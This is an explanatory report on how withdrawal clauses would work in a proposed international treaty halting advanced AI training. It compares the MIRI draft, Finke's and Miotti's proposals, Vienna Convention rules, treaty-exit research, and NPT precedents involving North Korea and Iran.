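# Withdrawal Clauses in a Treaty to Halt AI Development

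## What an AI halt would forbid and how states leave treaties

A withdrawal clause is the article of a treaty that lets one party leave lawfully without the consent of the others. Most modern treaties contain one. A treaty to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (a halt, for short) would forbid its parties to train or develop AI systems above a stated limit. It would also set a lifting rule, which is a procedure, usually a vote, for relaxing or ending the halt for all parties. A withdrawal clause would matter a great deal in such a treaty because a state that lost a vote to lift the halt could leave instead of accepting the result. It could give notice, wait out the notice period (the time between its announcement and the end of its obligations) and then train systems above the limit, while the states that outvoted it remained bound.

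A state in that position compares staying with its outside option, which is what it can expect to get if it leaves. It also counts the exit cost, which is all the harm it would suffer by leaving, including sanctions and the loss of trade, hardware and trust. The wording of the withdrawal clause affects both. A state that has given notice or left is the departing state, and the states still under the treaty are the remaining parties.

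As of December 2026, no halt is in force, and the terms of one exist only in drafts. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They plan to exchange practices for testing models and set up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After a summit in November, the US Treasury Secretary described a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these arrangements limits the training of a model.

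### What the MIRI draft forbids

One such draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the full text of a treaty in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published it in November 2025 and has since revised it. The MIRI draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before it is trained, so the draft limits the computation used in training. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

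Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned must first send the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues intend that ceiling mainly for models that predate the treaty, since developers have already released many of them openly and no government can recall them.

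Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP) and about two years to perform 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the chips are. Under Article V, each party has 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) and bring it into a declared site open to inspection. Governments must update their registers of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners keep their chips and may still use them for permitted work, such as running older models.

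Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips in working order shortens the breakout time, which is the time a state needs, after restarting development, to build a system that the halt was meant to prevent. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips are left intact, the breakout time depends heavily on whether a departing state may keep them.

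The draft also restricts research, because a fixed limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that pace continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would reach the level that had required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The limit would then have to be lowered to keep the halt equally strict, so the power to change it is as important as the limit itself.

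### Who may change the limits

The MIRI draft gives that power to two bodies. An Executive Council sets policy and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections and updates the technical rules. The Council begins with the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of only those two.

Article XIV, on revision, allows only the Council to amend the treaty. An amendment takes effect once the Council's members reach consensus, and the article does not require the other parties to ratify it. Those parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but may reject.

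Some changes to the halt do not require an amendment under Article XIV. Article III lets the Technical Body change technical definitions and safeguards, and Article IV expressly lets it change the training thresholds in the same way, subject to a veto by any member of the Council. In urgent cases, where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that counts as covered or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This emergency power is plainly meant for tightening the halt, but the wording does not limit it to that, and a drafter who wants that limit would need to add it. The Technical Body can also authorize exceptions above 10^24 FLOP for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, again subject to veto.

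Under this draft, if Washington wants to raise the threshold and Beijing does not, the threshold stays where it is, whichever route the proposal takes. A party outside the Council has no vote, and if it objects to an amendment, its last resort is to leave. The articles also contain no test for when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions in their commentary, among them a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), but they leave the details open. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to end the halt, with no agreed standard to settle the question.

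The paper describes the consensus rule as making the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". That holds as long as the state applying the pressure remains a party, but Article XV lets any party leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A withdrawal clause with this wording, which is familiar to arms control lawyers, is called an extraordinary-events clause.

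### Withdrawal, breach and the other ways out

A state can stop observing a treaty in several ways, and the law treats them differently. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) distinguishes withdrawal from breach. A state that withdraws announces publicly that it is leaving, follows the procedure in the treaty and ends its future obligations without wronging anyone. In a breach, the state breaks an obligation that still binds it, often in secret.

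A state in breach generally remains a party, keeps its seat and access to meetings, and remains subject to any penalties the treaty provides. A state that withdraws properly loses its say in the treaty's institutions, and the remaining parties normally can no longer use the treaty's sanctions against it for what it does afterwards. Under a halt, a government that secretly trains a model of 10^25 FLOP is in breach. So is a government that gives notice and starts the same run a month later, because its obligations last until the notice period ends. A government that waits out the full period and performs any duties attached to leaving can then start the run without breaching the treaty. Helfer notes that if a state skips a required step, international law treats its withdrawal as ineffective and the state as a party that has stopped complying.

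Suspension keeps the treaty in place but pauses some or all of its obligations for a time, either for every party or only between certain parties. Expiry ends a treaty on a date or event specified in its text. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, so it never expires. The parties can also agree to end a treaty. Such an agreement is similar to a decision under the lifting rule, but the two can differ, because the parties could raise the training limit a hundredfold and still keep the inspectors, the registers and the Council.

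### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, supplies rules for matters that a treaty leaves open. China is a party to it. The United States signed it but has not ratified it, although it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. That is a reason to write the exit rules into the text of a halt treaty built around these two countries.

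Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty mentions neither termination nor withdrawal, Article 56 bars a party from leaving unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer reports that scholars still dispute whether this presumption against withdrawal reflects customary law, and which kinds of treaty imply a right to withdraw. A halt treaty with no withdrawal clause would therefore leave its parties arguing over whether they could withdraw.

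Article 60 deals with material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may terminate or suspend it. In a treaty with more parties, the others can unanimously suspend or terminate it, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any of them except the offender may suspend the treaty for itself. A secret training run by a major power could well be such a breach. A strict withdrawal clause therefore does not by itself keep a state bound if it can show that a rival has cheated.

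An outvoted state might also invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, but the conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke a change caused by its own breach of an international obligation to the other parties. Rapid progress in AI would be a weak ground, since the parties to a halt would have signed because they expected it. Helfer observes that such excuses are construed narrowly in international law, so a state that acts on them usually ends up in breach.

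Article 70 sets out the consequences of a treaty ending, and the same rules apply when a single state withdraws. The departing state no longer has to perform the treaty, but it remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, and rights and legal situations that the treaty had already created remain. Because these rules apply only if the treaty does not provide otherwise, negotiators can write in surviving obligations, which bind a state even after its withdrawal takes effect. They could, for example, require a departing state to keep admitting inspectors. Without such a provision, that duty normally ends along with the duty to respect the training limit.

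Under Article 44, a state that withdraws must ordinarily leave the whole treaty. An outvoted government could not withdraw from the ceiling on training and keep its seat on the Council unless the treaty or the other parties allowed it.

### The parts of a withdrawal clause

A withdrawal clause has up to five working parts. The table sets them beside Article XV as Scher and colleagues drafted it.

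| Part | What it settles | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | When a party may leave, and who judges whether the condition holds | Extraordinary events that jeopardize the country's supreme interests; the departing state decides |
| Statement of reasons | Whether the departing state must explain itself | No requirement |
| Recipient | Who must receive the notice | The Coalition Technical Body |
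| Notice | How long the obligations continue after the announcement | Twelve months |
| Duties on leaving | What the departing state must do before it goes | Give up or disable its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment, under supervision |

The MIRI draft takes its grounds for withdrawal from arms control treaties but, unusually for such a clause, doesn't require a departing state to explain its decision, so the second row has an empty place. Most treaties let a party leave without explanation, and Helfer found that the typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that names the treaty and the date. Arms control treaties are the main exception. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States later left, required a departing state to name the extraordinary events in its notice, and Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule. The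 draft's provision in the last row goes well beyond precedent, as MIRI acknowledges.

### How often states leave

Helfer used the records of the United Nations and other treaty offices to test lawyers' long-held belief that withdrawal is rare. He counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. These withdrawals were concentrated in a small share of treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a party in this way. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14 per cent for those concluded in the first five years after the war.

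The total includes trivial exits as well as important ones. Governments withdraw from obsolete agreements, and some labour and shipping conventions require a state to leave the old version when it ratifies the new one. Helfer also had no way to count threats to leave, which can change a treaty even if no state leaves. His figures show that states regularly leave treaties, but not how likely a great power would be to abandon a security treaty it had come to resent.

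They also leave out bilateral treaties, where he reports that withdrawals are much more common. When one of two parties leaves, the treaty ends for both. A halt that began as an agreement between the United States and China would end if either withdrew before other states joined.

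## Deciding whether the treaty should allow withdrawal

Drafters of a treaty to halt AI development have five options. The treaty can let any party leave for any reason, allow withdrawal only under a stated condition, omit any mention of withdrawal, forbid it, or run for a fixed term that the parties may renew.

| Option | What it does | A real treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Open right | Any party may leave on notice, without giving a reason | Paris Agreement on climate change (2015), from three years after it took effect |
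| Conditional right | A party may leave only if a stated condition holds | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), in the case of extraordinary events |
| Silence | The text has no exit rule, so the Vienna Convention's presumption against withdrawal applies | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) |
| Express ban | No party may leave unless the others release it | No known example |
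| Fixed term with renewal | The treaty ends on a set date unless the parties extend it | New START (2010), ten years with an extension of up to five |

The options differ mainly in what a state can do after it loses a vote to lift the halt. With an open right to withdraw, it can leave by giving notice. With a conditional right, it must first claim that the condition holds. If the treaty is silent or bans withdrawal, the state must get the other parties' consent to leave or break its obligations. Under a fixed term, it can wait for the treaty to end.

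Helfer wrote in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) that he knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal. The closest example in his earlier work is a 1934 treaty between the United States and Cuba, which keeps the American lease of Guantánamo Bay in force until both governments agree to change or end it. Cuba therefore cannot end the lease alone, although the United States can do so by abandoning the base.

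Negotiators can also combine the options. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and has since expired, had a fixed term but also let either side leave early over extraordinary events. Some treaties allow withdrawal only at fixed intervals. Drafters worried that a state would leave the day after losing a vote could copy that design and schedule the withdrawal periods well away from votes. However, a state facing a real emergency between those periods might stop complying.

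### What a right to leave gains and costs

The case for a withdrawal clause rests on uncertainty, because governments negotiate without knowing how other states will behave or what shocks will come. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares such a clause to an insurance policy. Nobody can force states to ratify a treaty, and an easy way out reduces what they expect to lose if it turns out badly. Helfer argues that more states will therefore join, and that they can accept deeper obligations than they would without a way to leave. The clause also gives a state that finds the treaty unbearable a reason to leave openly instead of cheating in secret. This matters in a halt because other governments might discover a secret training run too late.

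The same clause weakens everyone's trust that the obligations will last, because a party may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. States that would prefer to cooperate foresee this and commit less to the treaty. In a halt, that commitment would include dispersing research teams and giving up plans for larger data centres. A government that expects its rival to leave within two years would keep its engineers together and its sites ready. This would shorten its own breakout time and give the rival more reason to leave.

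A strict clause can also be useful during negotiations. Helfer observes that banning withdrawal, or allowing it only narrowly, discourages states from joining if they are not serious about complying. This helps when a treaty can work with a small group of committed members, but a halt needs both the United States and China, even if either government is doubtful.

Researchers have also applied the participation argument to environmental treaties. Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, note that these treaties have struggled to attract and keep enough members because a state can benefit from other states' restraint without joining. They cite earlier theories that a withdrawal clause, especially one with a long notice period, can partly offset this temptation to free-ride. A state outside an AI halt would face a similar temptation,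 and a much stronger one if it could build the system that the others had given up.

The claim that exit allows deeper commitments is disputable. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models a government that is unsure what domestic policies it will want later. This uncertainty makes cooperation attractive, but it also means the government might renege. The chance of exit depends on how deep the cooperation is. In this model, the possibility of exit lowers the optimal initial level of cooperation, and full cooperation is never optimal.

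The disagreement with Helfer is partly about what the parties can control. He compares treaties with and without an exit clause, whereas the model deals with the possibility that a state will leave, which may remain even if the treaty forbids it. The model's result suggests that negotiators who expect departures should consider a milder limit, perhaps a higher ceiling on training, that governments would have less reason to escape.

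### How often treaties include the right

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered treaties. According to Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, 60 per cent of them contained an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

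The security figure is a weak precedent for omitting the clause. Most of the agreements in the sample were bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in multilateral treaties. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent of them. A treaty with no exit clause may also have an end date. In a separate random sample of 146 treaties, Koremenos found that about two-thirds had a finite duration.

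Major arms treaties are a closer comparison. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the exit terms of several, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. All of these let a party withdraw in response to extraordinary events.

Koremenos and Nau also tested whether the design of a treaty's exit clause depends on the problem the treaty is meant to solve. In an enforcement problem, each state gains by cheating while the others comply. In a commitment problem, a government wants to make a promise that it or its successor may later want to break. Treaties addressing enforcement problems tended to have longer notice periods, while those addressing commitment problems tended to have longer waiting periods before any state could leave.

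A halt would face both problems. Each party could gain an advantage by training while its rivals refrained, and a government might sign because it feared AI and later be replaced by one that cared more about growth. If drafters followed the pattern in the sample, they would require long notice and also bar withdrawal for the first few years. The Paris Agreement barred it for three years. These findings describe what negotiators chose and do not show that the clauses kept states from leaving.

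### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a state values a halt at 10 if it works out well, but sees a 20 per cent chance that it turns out badly, perhaps because a country outside the treaty overtakes it. In the bad case, the state would lose 50 if it had to stay in the treaty, but only 5 if it could leave. The smaller loss would come from waiting out the notice period and from diplomatic damage.

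Without a right to leave, the expected value of joining is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 50) = −2, so the state refuses. With the right, it is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 5) = 7, so the state joins. The state would join only if it put the chance of a bad outcome below one in six without the right, or below two in three with it.

Suppose that the other parties gain 10 if this state joins and stays, but lose 30 if it joins and then leaves, because they have shut down their own programmes in the meantime. If the state were certain to stay, they would gain 10. With a right to leave, their expected value is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2, which is 8 less than under a treaty that the state could never leave. But the state would not have joined that treaty, so their alternative was no treaty, which is worth 0.

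The answer changes if the state would lose less by being trapped in the treaty, say 30 instead of 50. Without a right to leave, joining is now worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2, so the state signs. Adding the right raises its expected value by 5 but lowers that of the others by 8, so they should resist the clause or demand something in return.

The chance of departure also depends on how easy the clause makes leaving. In the example, the state leaves only if the treaty turns out badly for it. If it also left when the treaty was merely inconvenient, and the total chance of departure rose above 25 per cent, the other states would do better with no treaty. So they can accept a right to leave and still have good reason to insist on conditions on it.

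### How three proposals for AI answer the question

Finke's proposal combines a fixed term with a conditional right to leave. He assumes China and the members of NATO have agreed to a limit on training computation similar to the one in the MIRI draft. He also assumes that a few weaker states may remain outside the treaty and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. The treaty would end after five years, during which a new organization would draft "relaxation conditions", or tests for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address the risks of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.

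Finke would require the parties to agree to the conditions rather than let the organization decide alone, because some governments will fear AI more than others and an outside body might set tests that are too lax or too strict. If agreement by all parties seems too unlikely, he suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement is enough. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by the end of the fifth year, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

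Finke would apply the restrictions from the start and have the parties work out the conditions for relaxing them later. He adapted this sequence from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose signatories agreed to study the problem before committing to any cuts in emissions. He reverses their order because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion.

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. For this reason, Finke rates it low on accuracy, which he ranks as the most important quality of a relaxation condition. He also concedes that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last months preparing to train, and that companies could focus their lobbying on the renewal decision.

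His proposal lets a signatory leave on four months' notice, mainly because a state outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up with the signatories. He would drop this right if no such state existed. His clause still refers generally to extraordinary events, so a drafter who wanted to limit withdrawal to that danger would have to name it in the text.

Finke's reasons for dropping the clause are the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty only partly supports him. It ran for a minimum of about fourteen years, but after that any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without a reason, as Japan eventually did. It is a precedent for barring withdrawal for a time, and Finke's treaty without the clause would do much the same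 for five years.

The MIRI draft's consensus rule lets any member of the Executive Council block a relaxation of the halt, while Finke's plan lets any party whose agreement is needed for an extension block the extension. A government that wanted to resume training would therefore have less reason to withdraw from Finke's treaty, since it would wait at most five years before it could refuse to extend the halt. Under the MIRI draft, the halt has no expiry date, so withdrawal is the government's only way to escape the halt if the Council stays divided. The drawback of Finke's approach is that the halt could lapse before anyone knew how to safely build the systems it prohibits.

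An older draft treaty, in Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also allows withdrawal. It bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as the MIRI draft's ban on training, and sets no end date. Article XIII lets a party withdraw over extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject, with no initial waiting period, if it gives six months' notice and states what those events were.

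Under Miotti's treaty, a state that wanted to resume training would have a clear procedure for withdrawing, but none for lifting the ban until the parties agreed to create an international agency. Article VI would let that agency lift the threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith to set the agency up. Annual conferences would review the threshold, but the text contains no voting rule for changing it.

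### Whether leaving the clause out would bind a great power

Great powers have left treaties that had no exit clause. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight of its Eastern European allies left the World Health Organization, whose constitution did not provide for withdrawal. The United States withdrew from the protocol that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights. That protocol had no exit clause either, and the United States did not give the twelve months' notice that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires in such cases.

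Smaller states have done the same. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s. Helfer found that all of these states, and those that had left the World Health Organization, returned within a few years. They accepted the fiction that they had merely stopped participating, and often paid part of the dues they had missed. Some scholars take this as proof that international law forbids withdrawal from treaties that don't mention it. Helfer instead concludes that forbidding withdrawal may not be the best way to sustain cooperation. UNESCO's members seem to have thought so too, since after the departures they adopted an American amendment that allowed withdrawal.

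A three-year absence from a health organization does limited damage, but a great power that left a halt for three years could train the system that the treaty was meant to prevent, and rejoining would not undo that.

North Korea provides the best evidence that a treaty without a withdrawal clause can keep a state from leaving. In 1997 it tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Secretary-General's position was that North Korea could leave only if every other party consented, and Denmark formally refused. North Korea submitted an overdue report under the Covenant in 2000 and took part in its review the following year. But staying in meant little more for the government than paperwork and some criticism, while giving up advanced AI would be a far greater sacrifice for a major power.

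Domestic law might add some restraint on withdrawal. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions have rules on leaving or ending treaties, and all but four of these require the legislature to approve at least some exits. Courts can also intervene. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government's notice to leave the International Criminal Court was unconstitutional, and the government revoked it.

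In the United States, the conventional view is that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress if the withdrawal is valid under international law. Omitting a withdrawal clause would weaken a president's claim to that power but might not stop the withdrawal, because the Supreme Court has been reluctant to decide such cases. In 1979 it dismissed a challenge to President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan. Helfer expects leaders of authoritarian states to decide on withdrawal alone, whatever their constitutions provide. A treaty without the clause could therefore restrain the United States slightly more than China, and American negotiators would probably object to that.

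A government may also stop complying without withdrawing. Russia suspended its participation in New START, alleging American violations, although the treaty gave it a right to leave. Finke expects that, if signatories cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure, a great power will comply mainly to protect its reputation. He adds that violations are more likely when a treaty leaves states too little freedom, a warning that applies to his own suggestion of dropping the withdrawal clause.

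The worked example changes if the state would leave even without a withdrawal clause. Suppose it would lose 10 instead of 5 by leaving unlawfully. Joining a treaty without the clause would then be worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6 to the state, so it would sign. But the others might get no warning before it left. If a sudden departure made them lose 40 instead of 30, their expected value would be (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 40) = 0, compared with 2 under a treaty that allowed withdrawal. Omitting the clause would help the others only if the larger loss from leaving unlawfully made the state noticeably less likely to leave.

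An outright ban on withdrawal would make a breach plainer and strengthen the case for sanctions, but to a great power those added consequences look small next to what is at stake. A government that had decided to train banned AI systems would also have no lawful procedure to follow and little reason to announce its plans. If the treaty includes a right to leave, its drafters can ask for advance notice, continued inspections or the surrender of chips in return.

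## Setting the grounds for leaving and deciding who judges them

If a treaty lets its parties leave only for certain reasons, its drafters must define those reasons and decide who judges whether they apply. The best-known extraordinary-events clause is Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal under Article X, and other governments still dispute whether it left lawfully. Iran spent much of 2026 threatening to withdraw too.

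### The wording of Article X

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives each party the right to withdraw, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of those events. Finke's survey of treaties gives the notice period as six months, but it is three in the treaty text.

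The treaty does not define "extraordinary events", but the adjective seems to exclude developments that the parties expected when they signed. Under a halt, steady progress in AI would be hard to call extraordinary. A sudden discovery that let anyone train a dangerous system far below the limit would qualify more easily. The events must also already "have jeopardized" a country's interests, so a government that only fears a future danger would have trouble showing that its case fits the wording.

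The phrase "related to the subject matter" ties the events to nuclear weapons, so a dispute over fishing rights would not count, but it still allows for broad security fears. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), the American and Soviet drafters had to take account of Italian and West German fears that NATO might dissolve. The same phrase would exclude much less in a halt treaty, because so many industries and armed forces use AI. A government could plausibly link a fall in chip exports, a cyberattack or a lost military advantage to the subject of the treaty. To exclude such claims, drafters would need to tie the phrase to something narrower, such as the training of systems above the limit.

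In ordinary language, "supreme interests" suggests national survival rather than commercial loss, which is a high bar. But the text gives no test for when a party has met that bar, and each party decides for itself.

The second paragraph of Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the NPT should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely. A state that opposed this and wanted to leave would have had to claim that the outcome was an extraordinary event, even though the decision had been scheduled 25 years in advance.

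The treaty's drafters can rule out that argument with one sentence stating that a decision under the lifting rule, or a failure to reach one, is not an extraordinary event. An outvoted government could still leave, but it would have to find another event to cite, and the other parties could compare its explanation with what it said during the vote.

### Whether the departing state is the only judge

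The first argument for letting each state judge its own grounds comes from the wording of Article X. The departing state is the one that "decides", and its notice must list the events that "it regards as" a danger. Article X gives no one the power to accept or reject that statement. The omission seems deliberate, because the negotiators did specify who must approve an amendment. Article VIII requires a majority that includes all the parties with nuclear weapons.

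Officials who wanted to deter withdrawal have accepted much of this. The United States said in 2005 that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right", although other parties could respond to it (statement reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Pierre Goldschmidt led safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, when North Korea withdrew. Ford recounts that Goldschmidt acknowledged in 2020 that the explicit clause made it "impossible" to deny states the right, and proposed ways to dissuade them from using it.

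The most detailed case against is Bunn and Rhinelander's *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005). Bunn served on the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. They compare Article X with its model, the withdrawal clause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not mention the Security Council or require a statement of events. When the NPT's drafters added both, Brazil objected that they would limit withdrawal. The Soviet representative defended the additions, saying that the treaty's effectiveness was bound to be related to the Council's powers to keep the peace.

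Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the parties meant the Council to examine withdrawals, and that the Council may delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatens peace. Mohammed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations, also thought that the Council should have the chance to examine a state's grounds. Bunn and Timerbaev, who took part in the negotiations, say that the other parties, as well as the Council, may judge the reasons a state gives.

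The drafting history is convincing evidence that the negotiators wanted the Security Council to be involved, but weaker evidence that the Council can invalidate a state's grounds for leaving. The UN Charter lets the Council act when there is a threat to peace, so it could restrain even a state whose grounds were genuine. If the Council doesn't act, a state with poor grounds still leaves once the three months are over. Nielsen and Simpson see the text as a compromise between the superpowers that opens with an unconditional right to withdraw and then adds a condition.

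The ABM Treaty shows how little a state may have to prove when it alone judges its grounds for leaving. The treaty's withdrawal clause resembled the NPT's but did not involve the Security Council. When the United States left in 2002, President George W. Bush said publicly that the treaty hindered the development of defences against future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. His reason concerned possible future harm, although the clause covered events that had already done harm. Bunn and Rhinelander nevertheless accept that the withdrawal was lawful. Helfer writes more generally that few treaties require an explanation, and that the requirement is "easily satisfied" in those that do.

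Some governments have tried to narrow the right to withdraw from the NPT. In 2004 Germany proposed that no state should be able to withdraw while it was violating the treaty or was alleged to be. Others suggested that a departing state should first prove full compliance through inspections. The preparatory meetings for the 2005 review conference ended without agreement on any of these ideas.

### North Korea's notice of 1993 and its return in 2003

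North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal in 1993, after the IAEA had reported it to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement, which let inspectors check its nuclear material. China would not support measures to restrain North Korea, and the Council could agree only to call on it to admit inspectors. North Korea refused. The US Secretary of Defense concluded that force was necessary. Before anyone ordered an attack, the United States offered to negotiate, and North Korea halted its withdrawal.

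Bunn and Rhinelander date North Korea's reversal to the 89th day of the three-month notice period in their main text and to the last day in a note. They say North Korea took back its notice, but add that it later claimed only to have suspended it. The difference seemed unimportant at the time, because North Korea remained a party to the treaty and negotiated the 1994 Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States that restrained its plutonium production.

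The distinction became important in January 2003, when North Korea again announced that it was leaving after a dispute over suspected uranium enrichment. It cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea treated the announcement as a renewal of its 1993 notice, which gave the Security Council only one day before the withdrawal took effect.

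If North Korea only suspended its notice in 1993, one day of the notice period may have remained. If it revoked the notice, it had to give a new one and was bound until April 2003. The objection that it left without proper notice rests on the second view. Article X provides for no suspension, and a state that could pause its notice for ten years and then resume it would deprive the Council of the time the notice period was meant to provide.

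The Security Council never settled the question. It took no action on the withdrawal in 2003, apparently because its permanent members disagreed, and imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Finke reports that many parties do not recognize the withdrawal and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty, which implies that North Korea is still bound by it. Even critics of the withdrawal often write as though it had taken effect. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls it illegal but also counts North Korea as the first state to leave.

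The matter was still awkward in 2026, when negotiators at the NPT review conference removed a paragraph on North Korea's illicit weapons programme from the draft final document, apparently because Russia objected, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

Drafters of a halt treaty can avoid repeating the argument over the 1993 notice by letting a party revoke a notice but not suspend it, and by making any later notice start a new full period. This rule would not have solved the problem of a divided Council. North Korea's first notice also won it direct talks with the United States, so a government may give notice mainly to start a negotiation.

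### Iran's threat in 2026

Iran has sought similar leverage without giving notice. Evans notes in *Going, Going, Gone?* that Iranian officials raised the possibility of leaving after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. The threat became more serious after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and a new series of strikes that began on 28 February 2026.

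On 28 March Malek Shariati, a member of Iran's parliament, introduced a bill that would declare Iran's exit from the NPT, repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal, and endorse new partnerships for peaceful nuclear technology. Its supporters gave it "triple-urgency" status to speed its passage. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that Shariati quoted the extraordinary-events wording of Article X. Flatoff points out that parliament had not met in person since the strikes began, and that the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, could veto the bill. Meanwhile, Iran submitted five working papers to the NPT review conference, which is consistent with planning to stay in the treaty.

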